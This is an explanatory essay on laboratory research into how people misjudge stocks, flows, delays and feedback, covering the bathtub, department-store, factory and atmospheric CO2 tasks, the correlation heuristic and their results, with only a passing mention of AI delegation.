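# How people misjudge accumulation, delay and feedback: the laboratory evidence and what it suggests about AI delegation

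## Stocks, flows, delays and feedback

A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment and builds up or drains over time, such as the water in a tub. A flow is the rate at which something adds to a stock or takes from it, such as the water flowing from the tap each minute. Inventories, debts, populations and the carbon dioxide in the air are all stocks, and the amount of work organisations have delegated to AI systems may be one too. Since the 1980s, researchers in management science and psychology have run experiments on how well people reason about stocks and flows, about the delay between an action and its effect, and about feedback, in which a decision changes the conditions that later decisions respond to. Understanding these ideas takes only arithmetic, but the experiments depend on their exact meanings.

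An inflow adds to a stock and an outflow takes from it. The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow. Stocks and flows have different units. The water in a tub is measured in litres, and the flow from a tap in litres per minute. Sterman's textbook chapter *Stocks and Flows* (2009) suggests another way to distinguish them, by imagining a snapshot of the scene. Anything one could count or measure in the snapshot is a stock. A satellite image of a reservoir can help an engineer estimate how much water it holds, but not whether the level is rising.

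Several professions already distinguish stocks from flows in their own terms. Forrester (2009) points out in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* that the numbers on a company's balance sheet are stocks and those on its profit and loss statement are flows. Epidemiologists call the number of people who have a disease its prevalence and the rate of new cases its incidence. Sterman cites United Nations estimates for HIV at the end of 1998, when 33.4 million people had the virus, 5.8 million a year were catching it and 2.5 million a year were dying of AIDS, so the stock was growing by 3.3 million people a year. If new infections had dropped to 4 million a year with deaths unchanged, the number of people with HIV would still have gone up.

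The rule behind this arithmetic is mass balance: a stock changes only by what flows in and out. In symbols, with S(t) for the stock after t minutes and S(0) for the stock at the start:

S(t) = S(0) + the sum, over minutes 1 to t, of (inflow − outflow)

When flows vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, but Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) stress in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that nobody needs calculus to understand how a stock behaves. A stock rises while its inflow is larger than its outflow, falls while the outflow is larger, and holds steady only when the two are equal. This is true whether the flows themselves are growing or shrinking.

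### A tub, minute by minute

Suppose a tub holds 20 litres and drains at 4 litres a minute. Somebody is slowly closing the tap, so the inflow falls from 10 litres a minute to 1 in steps of 1.

| Minute | Inflow (litres/minute) | Outflow (litres/minute) | Net flow (litres/minute) | Level at end of minute (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +6 | 26 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | +5 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | +4 | 35 |
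| 4 | 7 | 4 | +3 | 38 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | +2 | 40 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 41 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 40 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 38 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 35 |

The inflow and the net flow are both highest in minute 1, but the level peaks later, at 41 litres at the end of minutes 6 and 7. Until then, the tub keeps filling as the tap closes, but more slowly each minute, gaining 6 litres in the first minute, 5 in the second and 4 in the third. After ten minutes, when the inflow is a tenth of what it was in minute 1, the tub still holds 15 litres more than at the start.

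One can find the peak without adding anything up by looking for the minute when the inflow falls to match the outflow. The starting quantity doesn't affect the timing. A tub that began with 200 litres would peak in the same two minutes, at 221 litres. Someone who expected the water level to follow the tap, a shortcut researchers call the correlation heuristic, would put the peak in minute 1 and expect the level to fall from then on.

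National debt, an example from *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002), works the same way. A government that runs a smaller deficit each year is still borrowing, so its debt keeps growing. Even stopping an inflow altogether doesn't empty a stock. The United States banned lead paint in 1978, but decades later much of the lead was still on the walls of inner-city housing, because it leaves only when somebody strips the paint or the building comes down.

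### Delay and the supply line

In this research, a delay is a process whose output lags behind its input. Every delay contains a stock, which is whatever has gone in and not yet come out. Sterman gives the example of a couple who post 1,000 wedding invitations at once. The stock of letters in transit jumps by 1,000, stays at that level until the first invitations arrive, and then starts to fall.

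Researchers use the term "supply line" for the stock of things that people have ordered or set in motion but that have not yet arrived or taken effect. Office buildings under construction and goods on order are both examples. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) describes a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver. The retailer must have 6,000 widgets on order at all times. If delivery slowed to twelve weeks, the retailer would need 12,000 on order to keep receiving 1,000 a week.

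Sterman compares hammering a nail with ordering dinner to explain why the supply line, which is what has been ordered but has not yet arrived, matters. A carpenter can check whether the nail sticks out, hit it if it does, and check again, because every blow takes effect at once and the nail does not climb back out of the board. A diner who follows the same routine orders dinner because he is hungry. When the waiter next passes, the food has not come and he is still hungry, so he orders another dinner without accounting for the first order.

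If the kitchen takes twenty minutes and the waiter passes every five, a diner who orders whenever he is still hungry will order on arrival and again after five, ten and fifteen minutes. He stops when the first plate arrives at twenty minutes, but three more dinners are on the way. He was right about his hunger each time, but he would have ordered only once if he had counted the supply line, meaning the dinners already in the kitchen.

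Nobody behaves like this in a restaurant, as Sterman more or less concedes. But he asks who has never overcooked a meal on an electric range, whose coils keep heating the pot after the cook turns the burner off. The heat left in the coils is also a supply line, though it is harder to see than the orders on a waiter's pad. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) also discusses drinking at some length. Alcohol in the stomach is the supply line for alcohol in the blood, so a guest who judges by how he feels now will pour the next glass too soon.

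### Feedback and overshoot

Feedback here, as in Sterman's work, means changes in the conditions of choice that a person's own past actions have caused, directly or indirectly. It does not mean comments on the person's performance. When a firm raises production, for example, the price of its product may fall, labour and materials may cost more, and competitors may react. The firm then has to deal with these changes when it next decides how much to produce.

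Some feedback reinforces a change. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, news of long queues at petrol stations in the north-eastern United States prompted drivers to fill tanks that were already nearly full, which made the queues longer. The experiments deal mostly with correcting loops, which engineers call negative feedback. In these, a person compares a stock with the level they want and acts to close the gap. In Forrester's example, a person filling a glass watches the water and turns the tap to slow the flow as the level nears the top.

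A loop of this kind settles smoothly if it has a single stock. To overshoot, it needs a second stock that can keep the first one moving after the gap has closed. Nathaniel Mass and Peter Senge, two early researchers in this field, made this argument in 1975, and Morecroft (2025) repeats it in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*. Mass and Senge found the common explanation, that delays cause the overshoot, too vague to be useful. Suppose the only stock is the population of rabbits in a closed field. Births exceed deaths at first, so the population grows. Crowding shortens the rabbits' lives until deaths match births, and growth stops. The population then stays where it is, because births and deaths change only when the population does and so remain equal.

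The supply line is such a second stock. Imagine a shopkeeper who orders enough to fill the empty space on her shelves but ignores goods already on the way. The space is still there the next day, so she orders again. By the time the first delivery fills the shelves, several more are on the road, and she ends up with far too much stock. She stops ordering, and the supply line runs dry while the surplus sells. When her stock next falls below the level she wants, nothing is due to arrive for a full delivery time. The shelves keep emptying, and she responds to the growing gap by ordering heavily. Her stock keeps swinging between too much and too little, even if her customers buy the same amount every week. Sterman insists that this oscillation comes from how people decide. A shopkeeper who subtracted the goods on order from the gap could bring her stock to its target without oscillation.

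Another kind of overshoot is unavoidable, however skilled the manager. Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, describe a factory whose orders jump without warning from 10,000 widgets a week to 11,000, and which needs four weeks to change its output. On the simplest assumptions, it ships 1,000 more widgets than it makes in each of those weeks, so its inventory falls by 4,000. Raising production to 11,000 would only stop the loss. To restore its inventory, the factory has to make more than it sells, say 12,000 a week for four weeks. Production therefore rises temporarily by 20 per cent in response to a 10 per cent rise in orders, even though nobody has made a mistake. To measure human error in a system like this, an experimenter must first work out how much of the swing is unavoidable because of mass balance.

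### Where the research came from

Jay Forrester, who founded the field of system dynamics, was an electrical engineer. During the Second World War he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on feedback controls for radar antennae and gun mounts, and he later led the building of early digital computers. He moved to MIT's new management school in 1956. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalls a conversation there with people from General Electric, who could not understand why their household appliance plants sometimes ran round the clock and then, within a few years, dismissed half their workers. Forrester was not entirely convinced by the obvious explanation, the business cycle. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, drew up columns for inventories, employees and orders in a notebook, and worked forward week by week in pencil. He found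 that employment could swing up and down even if incoming orders never changed.

According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, these plants were in Kentucky and their employment cycle lasted about three years. Blaming the business cycle for this pattern was an open-loop explanation, which means it attributed the pattern to outside events when people's own decisions had produced it through feedback.

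Forrester came to believe that such mistakes were general. Forrester (1971) wrote that "the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave," and argued that evolution had never required it to be. This was an engineer's claim about psychology, and pencil simulations of a factory could not test it.

Psychologists had meanwhile begun to study similar problems. In 1962 Ward Edwards distinguished static decisions from dynamic ones, in which the situation may change because of earlier decisions, on its own, or both. From the 1970s a group in Germany around Dietrich Dörner put people in charge of computer-simulated worlds. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, describe the best known of these, a small town called Lohhausen with more than 2,000 variables, which each participant ran as mayor for ten simulated years. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's better-known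 research on judgement had catalogued the rules of thumb people use and the errors that follow, but mostly in one-off problems where the situation doesn't respond to the answer. Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, thought this focus on one-off problems was why the psychology of judgement had had so little influence on theories of firms and markets. He therefore applied its experimental methods to the kind of system Forrester had studied.

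### Two kinds of experiment

Most of the experiments since then are paper tasks or simulations. In a paper task, the participant sees what flows into and out of a single stock, usually on a graph, and answers once by drawing or describing what the stock does. Booth Sweeney and Sterman made their bathtub problems as simple as they could. The flows are fixed in advance, there is no delay, and the numbers are round. The system has so little complexity that it can't explain a wrong answer. Trouble with the graph or the wording may still explain one, but experimenters can test for this by changing those one at a time.

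In a simulation, the participant makes repeated decisions, often as the manager of a firm or a natural resource. This adds delay and feedback to the task, and the participant's earlier decisions now partly determine the flows. In *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez (2025) distinguishes two sources of difficulty in simulations. One is the number of parts, as in Lohhausen. The other is dynamic complexity, which comes from the lags between actions and effects and from the way each choice shapes the next, and which can be high even in a simulation with very few parts.

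Simulations are closer than paper tasks to what managers and officials do, but their results are harder to interpret. A participant whose warehouse overflows may have misunderstood accumulation, forgotten the supply line, failed to notice that he was causing the swings himself, or just had too much to keep track of. Paper tasks can test the understanding of accumulation by itself, but they ask participants to describe a system, whereas in life people mostly have to act on one. The two abilities need not go together. Someone who gets the shower to the right temperature by feel every morning might still draw the wrong curve for the water level in a bathtub.

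## Paper tasks about bathtubs, bank balances and shops

The best-known paper task shows a bathtub above a graph of the water running in and draining out over sixteen minutes. The tub starts with 100 litres in it, and the participant has to draw how much it holds over time on an empty graph below, which has the same time axis. Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave this task to students on an introductory system dynamics course at MIT's Sloan School of Management, before the course had reached stocks and flows. Some students got a version with the same numbers about a company's cash balance, with receipts flowing in and expenditures flowing out. The students had about ten minutes, and their answers did not count towards a grade.

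### Two patterns of inflow

Water drained at a constant 50 litres a minute in every version, but the inflow followed one of two patterns. In the square-wave task, the inflow ran at 75 litres a minute for four minutes, dropped at once to 25 for the next four, and then repeated. The tub gains 25 litres a minute and then loses 25 a minute, so the correct drawing is a zigzag of straight lines between 100 and 200 litres.

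In the sawtooth task, the inflow starts at 100 litres a minute, falls steadily to zero by minute 4 and climbs steadily back to 100 by minute 8. It falls to match the outflow of 50 litres a minute at minute 2, so the water level peaks then, and it rises to match the outflow again at minute 6, when the level is lowest. Over the first two minutes the net flow shrinks steadily from 50 litres a minute to zero, so the tub gains 50 litres, which is the area of the triangle under the net flow graph (half of 50 × 2). The level therefore curves up from 100 litres to 150, falls back through 100 at minute 4 and reaches 50 at minute 6. It returns to 100 litres at minute 8, so the tub holds the same amount with the tap fully open as it did with the tap shut at minute 4.

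Booth Sweeney and Sterman scored the drawings against a list of features, seven for the square wave and eight for the sawtooth, and gave one point per feature. Each percentage is the share of students who earned that point, with both stories combined.

| Feature of the drawing | Square wave (182 students) | Sawtooth (150 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock rises while inflow exceeds outflow | 80% | 47% |
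| Stock falls while outflow exceeds inflow | 80% | 44% |
| Stock never jumps | 89% | 99% |
| Peaks and troughs come when the net flow changes sign | 86% | 40% |
| Line is straight, or curves, as it should | 78% | 28% |
| Line is as steep as the net flow requires | 66% | 47% at the steepest rise, 45% at the steepest fall |
| Stock gains and loses the right amounts | 63% | 37% |
| Average over all features | 77% | 48% |

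Several of these features need no calculation. For example, the water level must rise whenever the graph shows more water coming in than going out. A fifth of the students broke this rule in the square-wave task, and more than half broke it in the sawtooth task. Nearly all the students had studied calculus, and more than half had first degrees in engineering, computing, mathematics or science. Academic background made no consistent difference to the scores. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote the correct equations in the margin and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

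The most common error in the sawtooth task was to work out the right water levels at minutes 2, 4, 6 and so on, but join them with straight lines instead of curves. Students who did this understood accumulation fairly well. Others made much worse errors, drawing the level jumping up and down in time with the inflow, or falling while the tub was filling.

Later papers repeat one figure from this research, that only 36 per cent of the students answered correctly. Cronin and Gonzalez (2007), in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, quote it without saying which inflow it refers to. It applies only to the sawtooth bathtub, as Sterman makes clear in *All models are wrong*. On the square wave, students with the bathtub story averaged 83 per cent of the available points. Sterman adds that the 36 per cent rests on generous marking, which must be true because in the detailed scoring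 only 28 per cent drew the changing slope of the sawtooth solution correctly.

In the square-wave task, students averaged 83 per cent when the story was about a bathtub and 69 per cent when it was about cash. Some of those who read about cash assumed that the company was paid once a week, so they drew its balance in steps, a mistake Booth Sweeney and Sterman call "spreadsheet thinking". In the harder sawtooth task, the bathtub gave no advantage (46 per cent, against 51 for cash).

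The study also included the factory from the previous section, which has to rebuild its inventory after orders jump by making more than it sells for a while. Of the 225 students who sketched production, 44 per cent drew it rising above orders and 11 per cent drew a rise of the right size. About half of the students also had to sketch the inventory, and nine in ten of these contradicted their own sketch of production. Some, for instance, showed the inventory recovering while the factory made exactly as much as it sold.

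Students who had played the beer distribution game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, scored higher on the factory task. But they seem mainly to have remembered that production in the game swings up and down. One drew large swings and wrote beside them, "this is the beer game, right?" Former players were not significantly better at making production and inventory consistent with each other.

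### People in a shop

Students could fail the bathtub task because they draw or read graphs badly, make arithmetic mistakes or run out of time. Sterman therefore devised a task that requires no drawing, adapting an idea from Günther Ossimitz, who had tested university students in Austria. Two jagged lines on a graph show how many people enter and leave a department store each minute for 30 minutes. Participants must say in which minute the most people entered, in which minute the most left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people. For each question, they can instead tick a box marked "can't be determined".

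Cronin and colleagues report the answers of 173 students on the MIT course, counting any answer within a minute of the right one as correct. Almost everyone could read the graph, with 96 per cent identifying when the most people entered (minute 4) and 95 per cent when the most people left (minute 21). Only 44 per cent identified when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. Sterman's earlier paper gives almost the same percentages for 172 students, who were probably the same class, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

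Neither question about the number of people in the store requires arithmetic. The line for people entering is above the line for people leaving until minute 13, when they cross, and below it afterwards. The store fills while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at minute 13. It empties after that, so it must be emptiest at either the beginning or the end.

Whether the store is emptiest at the beginning or the end depends on which of two areas on the graph is larger. The area between the lines before minute 13 is the number of people the store gains, and the area after minute 13 is the number it loses. The researchers made the later area twice the earlier one, so the store loses more people than it gained and is emptiest at minute 30. When the researchers asked twelve members of the school's support staff which area was larger, all twelve chose correctly.

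The table below shows the numbers of people entering and leaving in a shorter version of the task, with 12 minutes instead of 30. The last two columns, which the students did not see, show the net flow and the change in the number of people since the start.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
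| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

More people enter in minute 4 than in any other, and the net inflow is largest in minute 2, but the store is fullest at the end of minutes 6 and 7, when it holds 12 more people than at the start. It then loses 24. The task doesn't give the number of people in the store at the start, but as with the tub in the previous section, the answers don't depend on it. In the original task, 17 per cent of students ticked "can't be determined" for the fullest minute and 25 per cent for the emptiest, and some of them may have thought they needed the starting number.

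### Testing other explanations

Cronin and colleagues used the shop task to test several reasons why people who understand accumulation might still get it wrong. Thirty minutes of data might be too much to keep in mind, or a line graph might be a confusing way to show people walking through a door. They gave a later MIT class the twelve-minute version as a line graph, bar graph, table or paragraph of text.

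| Display | Students | Found the fullest minute | Found the emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph, 30 minutes (earlier class) | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table, 12 minutes | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Text, 12 minutes | 59 | 47% | 42% |

The researchers concluded that neither the amount of data nor the way it was displayed explained the poor performance. The results for tables and text support this, since students given the numbers without a graph did no better than those given graphs. The bar graph results fit the conclusion less well. The researchers compared the bar graph only with the twelve-minute line graph, and found that its advantage fell just short of statistical significance. But students given the twelve-minute bar graph scored about 24 percentage points higher on both questions than the earlier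 class, which had a 30-minute line graph. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance with this many students, although the classes came from different years and might have differed in other ways. A short, clear display probably helps, but about a third of the students who had one still could not find the minute when the shop was fullest.

Cronin and Gonzalez simplified the graph further, to five points, with the two flows as straight parallel lines. Students could solve this version by adding and subtracting small numbers, but only 37 per cent of those who saw it found when the store was fullest. This is strong evidence against the idea that people fail because the calculations overload them.

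Another possibility is that people understand accumulation in familiar settings but fail to recognise it in a shop. Cronin and colleagues gave 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University the same graph with one of three stories, about people in a shop, water in a tub, or the speeds of two cars, where the stock is the distance between them. Most people in every group failed to identify the minute when the stock was largest, with 22 per cent right for the shop, 23 per cent for the tub and 38 per cent for the cars.

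This experiment was too small to rule out a large benefit from the familiar story. Three of the 13 people given the tub (23 per cent) were right, compared with four of the 18 given the store. By the exact test the researchers used, at least nine of the 13 would have had to be right for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

Cronin and Gonzalez used somewhat larger groups, giving 81 students a task about either the store or a personal bank account, which everybody has some experience of managing. They told about half of each group that the researchers would personally inspect their answers and use them to compare the university with other highly ranked schools, a standard way of getting people to think harder. In each of the four combinations, between 32 and 43 per cent of students identified when the store or account was fullest, and there was no sign that the bank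 account or the warning helped.

In the most direct test of effort, Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly, but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. The experimenter marked wrong answers without explaining them and sent the students back to try again. Another 37 students answered the questions once, with no incentive. The chance to leave early did not help on the first try, when 16 per cent of the students offered it found the minute when the shop was fullest, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

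By the second attempt, 28 per cent of participants had found the correct answer, the crossing point on the graph, and by the third, 56 per cent had. The paper's text gives 81 per cent by the sixth attempt, but its table shows that this took seven. Six of the 32 participants never found it. Many expressed disbelief when the experimenter told them they were wrong, which suggests that they hadn't simply been careless. The 81 per cent figure may exaggerate how much people learned, because the graph has only a few conspicuous points, and someone who tries them one by one will eventually reach the right one without knowing why it is right.

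Finally, the researchers tried to remind people of what they might already know. Before the main task, 37 students at George Mason did a warm-up about a store that starts empty. Each minute for five minutes, ten people enter and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were in the store each minute. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got this wrong, and most of them wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, which is the net flow.

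None of the 18 students who got the warm-up wrong could then tell from a five-minute graph when the store was fullest, while about half of the 19 who got it right could. Of all the students given the warm-up, 27 per cent answered the graph question correctly, compared with 8 per cent of an earlier group of 37 who had no warm-up. That difference, too, narrowly missed significance. Cronin and colleagues infer that many participants lacked the knowledge the warm-up was supposed to activate.

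The vertical axis of the warm-up graph was labelled "People" instead of the original "People/Minute", which may have encouraged some students to take the gap between the lines for the number of people inside. Researchers have disputed whether such details of format cause the errors, and have since run many more experiments on the question. But a student who wrote five for every minute had to overlook that the people who came in during the first minute and stayed were still in the store in the second.

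### The correlation heuristic

The wrong answers followed a pattern. In the original shop task, 29 per cent of the students said the store was fullest at minute 8, when the net inflow is largest, and 30 per cent said it was emptiest at minute 17, when the net outflow is largest. Hardly anyone chose the minute when the most people entered. Most students evidently knew that departures matter as well as arrivals, but many treated the moment when the store was filling fastest as the moment when it was fullest.

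Booth Sweeney and Sterman had suggested, based on the bathtub drawings, that people who don't understand accumulation match the shape of the output to the shape of the input. Cronin and colleagues call this shortcut the correlation heuristic. In the square-wave task, where the inflow jumps, 11 per cent of students drew a stock that jumped. In the sawtooth task, where the inflow has sharp corners but no jumps, only two students in 150 drew a jump, and 48 per cent drew a stock with sharp corners.

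In their last experiment, Cronin and colleagues asked 282 MIT students to draw the number of people in a store over 30 minutes, because picking one minute on a graph can't show what somebody thinks happens in the others. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flows, without any numbers. A drawing counted as correct if the line moved in the right direction and grew steeper or flatter when it should, so students did not have to calculate anything. Of the drawings, 54 per cent were correct. Of the wrong ones, 71 per cent had exactly the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

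When both flows were constant, 83 per cent drew the stock correctly. When the outflow was constant and the inflow rose in an S-shaped curve, only 19 per cent did, and most of the others drew the S-shape again.

Many of the copied shapes were fairly minor mistakes. In one version the inflow starts level with the outflow and rises in a straight line, so the total grows faster and faster and the correct drawing curves upwards. More than half the students got this wrong, but nearly all of them drew a straight rising line, which has the right direction and misses only the acceleration. Fewer students got the direction wrong in other versions. When arrivals were falling but still exceeded departures, about one student in seven drew the number of people falling. When arrivals were rising but still below departures, nearly one in five drew the number rising. These shares are much smaller than the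 headline figure of 71 per cent would suggest.

People's use of the heuristic also depends on how the data are displayed. Cronin and colleagues found that, among wrong answers for the fullest minute in the twelve-minute task, the minute with the largest net inflow accounted for 44 per cent with the line graph, 16 per cent with the bar graph and 3 per cent with the table. The gap between two lines is easy to see, whereas a reader of a table has to subtract to find it. People with the table went wrong about as often as people with the line graph, but more than half of their wrong answers were "can't be determined". The underlying problem may therefore be a weak grasp of accumulation, which leads people to fall back on the correlation heuristic when a graph makes one point stand out.

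Cronin and Gonzalez doubt that copying a shape fully explains the errors. They gave the original shop graph to 36 management students, of whom 30 got the fullest minute wrong, and 25 of those 30 picked the minute with the largest net inflow. To find that minute, a person has to compare the two lines. Cronin and Gonzalez think such people do calculate, but with the wrong rule. They take the stock to be

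stock = inflow − outflow

when the rule is

new stock = old stock + inflow − outflow.

They leave out everything that had accumulated before. This account also fits the students who wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 in the warm-up. Those students subtracted correctly every time but never added the result to what was already there.

Their participants did know something about stocks. When the flows ran in parallel, so that the net flow was the same every minute, 56 per cent answered "can't be determined", compared with about 11 per cent on the original graph. Cronin and Gonzalez suggest that people looked for the most conspicuous point, found the same one for both questions, and realised that a store can't be fullest and emptiest at once.

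The origin of the heuristic is uncertain. Cronin and colleagues suspect that schooling reinforces it, because children practise many proportional problems, such as how many cups of water fill three buckets if two cups fill one. In such problems, more of one thing always means more of the other. None of these experiments tested whether schooling has this effect.

### Why the heuristic works under exponential growth

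The correlation heuristic gives the right answer in one important case, exponential growth. Suppose a tub holds 1 litre and gains 1 litre in the first minute, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth. It then holds 2, 4, 8 and 16 litres at the end of each minute. The net flow and the level both double every minute, so someone who drew the level by copying the shape of the net flow would be correct.

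This happens because an exponential is the only kind of curve that keeps its shape when it accumulates. Write N for the net flow at the start and g for its growth rate, so that the net flow at time t is N·e^(gt). Adding up the flow from the start gives the stock:

S(t) = S(0) + (N/g)·(e^(gt) − 1)

If the starting stock S(0) equals N/g, this simplifies to S(t) = (N/g)·e^(gt), which is the net flow multiplied by a constant. Otherwise, the match is imperfect at first and improves as growth makes the initial difference negligible.

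Cronin and colleagues point out that many economic quantities have grown in roughly this way for long periods. Between 1950 and 2005, the American federal deficit and the national debt had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match, even though the deficit is a flow and the debt is the stock it adds to. Such experience gives people little reason to distrust the heuristic.

The shortcut works while everything is growing but fails as soon as growth slows. The tub with the closing tap in the previous section kept filling for several minutes after its net flow began to shrink. The shortcut therefore misleads people at the turning point, when they most need to know whether the stock has stopped rising.

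### Beyond MIT

The early results came from one course at one university, but other teachers soon tried the tasks on their own students. Sterman mentions similarly poor results from Austrian undergraduates, business students at the University of Chicago and second-year students at the California Institute of Technology. The most detailed comparison is in Kapmeier's *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions* (2004), which covers two classes at the University of Stuttgart and one at the Stuttgart Institute of Management and Technology (SIMT), an international business school. Kapmeier used the square wave for the bathtub and the sawtooth for the cash balance. The table shows average scores on those two tasks and the share of students who answered each shop question correctly, alongside the MIT results.

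| Group | Bathtub, square wave | Cash balance, sawtooth | Shop: fullest minute | Shop: emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 83% | 51% | 44% | 31% |
| University of Stuttgart, 2002–03 | 83% | 52% | 44% | 26% |
| University of Stuttgart, 2003–04 | 83% | 42% | 49% | 36% |
| SIMT, 2003 | 65% | 34% | 42% | 26% |

These classes were small, the largest with 43 students, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Overall, their results were close to MIT's, particularly in the shop task, where at least 95 per cent of every class could read the flows. Some groups elsewhere did much worse. Ossimitz's 154 Austrian students, for example, averaged 42 per cent on the bathtub task.

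The two Stuttgart classes averaged 71 and 62 per cent on the factory task, while MIT students who had not played the beer game averaged 33. Kapmeier attributes the difference to the many hours German business students had already spent on production planning in earlier courses. If he is right, teaching people about a particular kind of stock can help them reason about it, though the same students had no such advantage on the shop task.

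Kapmeier also checked whether individual students who drew the bathtub rising whenever inflow exceeded outflow applied the same rule to the cash balance. In the 2003–04 class, following the rule in one task did not correlate with following it in the other, and in the 2002–03 class the correlation was weak. Some students followed the rule for water but not for money a few minutes later, so they are hard to classify as either understanding accumulation or not.

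One student who ticked "can't be determined" on the shop task commented that the answer was the sum of people entering minus the sum leaving, but that there was no time to calculate it. That student understood accumulation and missed only the shortcut of looking for the crossing point. Counting wrong answers on the task therefore somewhat overstates how many people lack the basic idea.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman considered a broader objection, that people fill bathtubs and manage bank accounts without trouble and have difficulty only with an artificial exercise. They accepted that people can do a task well in familiar surroundings and badly on paper, but replied that managers and officials mostly encounter stocks and flows on paper, as graphs, spreadsheets and reports.

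Booth Sweeney and Sterman give the example of American surveys on cocaine. In the late 1980s, government data began to show a sharp drop in the number of people who had ever used the drug. That number is a stock that only death can reduce, since nobody who has tried cocaine can go back to never having tried it. The system dynamics researcher Jack Homer showed in 1993 that the number could not have fallen so fast even if there had been no new users. He estimated that the true figure was still rising and would probably pass 60 million by 1995, when the government's estimate was about 25 million. The administration of George H. W. Bush had used the survey results as evidence that its war on drugs was working. Booth Sweeney and Sterman say that nobody in the drug policy establishment had pointed out the inconsistency before Homer.

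## Paper tasks about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere

Carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air is a stock, like the people in the shop. Burning fossil fuels and clearing forests add to it, and oceans and plants remove some of it. Scientists measure it in parts per million (ppm), the number of CO2 molecules in every million molecules of air. In 2007 Sterman and Booth Sweeney published an experiment in which 212 graduate students at MIT had to work out what emissions would bring this stock to a given level. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had studied economics.

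The students first read that CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere, in an excerpt from a summary for policymakers by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They then saw one of two scenarios. In one, CO2 rose gradually from its 2000 level of about 370 ppm to 400 ppm and levelled off by 2100. In the other, it fell to 340 ppm and levelled off. They also learned that emissions were roughly double what nature was removing.

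In one of the three answer formats, students drew two lines on a graph running to 2100, first the amount of CO2 they expected nature to remove each year and then the emissions that would produce the scenario. This let Sterman and Booth Sweeney check each student's emissions against their own estimate of removal. A student who knew nothing about oceans or forests could still answer correctly by making the two lines meet when CO2 levelled off.

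### What mass balance requires

A rough calculation shows how much emissions would have to fall for the concentration to level off at 400 ppm. Suppose emissions are 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year and removal stays at 4 billion, so the atmosphere gains 4 billion tonnes a year. Raising the concentration by 1 ppm takes about 2.1 billion tonnes, so raising it from 370 to 400 ppm takes about 63 billion. If emissions stayed at 8 billion tonnes a year, the concentration would reach 400 ppm in about 16 years. If they fell steadily instead, they would have to match removal within about 32 years, because the atmosphere would gain an average of 2 billion tonnes a year over that time, or 64 billion in total.

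The correlation heuristic, which Sterman and Booth Sweeney call pattern matching, gives a very different answer. In the first scenario, CO2 rises by about 8 per cent and levels off, so someone using the heuristic would answer that emissions do the same. In the second, CO2 ends about 8 per cent lower, so they would answer that emissions fall by about 8 per cent. The table shows the results of these two answers and some other paths, with removal fixed at 4 billion tonnes a year.

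| Emissions over 50 years (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | CO2 after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Rise steadily from 8 to 8.64 (heuristic answer for 400 ppm) | 473 ppm and rising |
| Stay at 8 | 465 ppm and rising |
| Fall steadily from 8 to 7.36 (heuristic answer for 340 ppm) | 458 ppm and rising |
| Fall steadily to 4 by year 32, then stay there | 400 ppm and steady |
| Fall steadily to zero by year 34, then stay there | 340 ppm and falling |

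The two scenarios are 60 ppm apart, but the emissions paths that the heuristic produces lead to CO2 levels only 15 ppm apart, both far too high. On the path that reaches 340 ppm, CO2 keeps rising for 17 years while emissions fall, and peaks at about 386 ppm when emissions drop to the rate of removal. Once CO2 reached 340 ppm, emissions could go back up to 4 billion tonnes a year without raising it.

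In reality, if CO2 stopped rising, removal by oceans and plants would gradually slow, and emissions would have to keep falling to match it. Oceans and plants are absorbing so much carbon now partly because CO2 has risen faster than they can adjust to it. The students did not need to know this, since the task accepted whatever removal they drew.

### What people drew

Among the students who drew both lines, 84 per cent drew lines that violated mass balance. In 63 per cent of the drawings, CO2 levelled off while emissions still exceeded removal, which is impossible because CO2 keeps rising as long as more is added than removed. Some later papers imply that the 84 per cent applies to all 212 students, but it covers only those who answered in this format.

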